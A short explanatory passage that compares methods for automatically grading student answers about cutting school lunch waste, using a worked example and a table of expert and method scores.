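One student proposes moving playtime before lunch, because pupils now leave food on their plates to get outside sooner. An expert would give this answer 5 points out of 5. Another student proposes smaller portions because smaller plates are easier to wash, a reason that has nothing to do with waste. An expert would give that one 2 points.

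| Answer | Expert | Single reference | Revised answer as reference | Second grading if unlike the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playtime before lunch | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller portions, irrelevant reason | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With the single reference, the grader marks the first student down for ignoring portion sizes and gives the second too much credit for mentioning them. Under the revision method, the reviser leaves the first answer almost unchanged but has to replace the second student's reason, and the grader notices that correction. With a second grading, a grader who hasn't seen the reference gives the first answer 5 points, and a teacher settles the disagreement in the student's favor, but nobody rechecks the second answer because it looks so much like the reference.

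Revision does better here because the reviser interpreted both answers correctly. If it had rewritten the first answer to recommend smaller portions, that student's score would have gone back to 2 points, and no teacher would have been there to catch the mistake.
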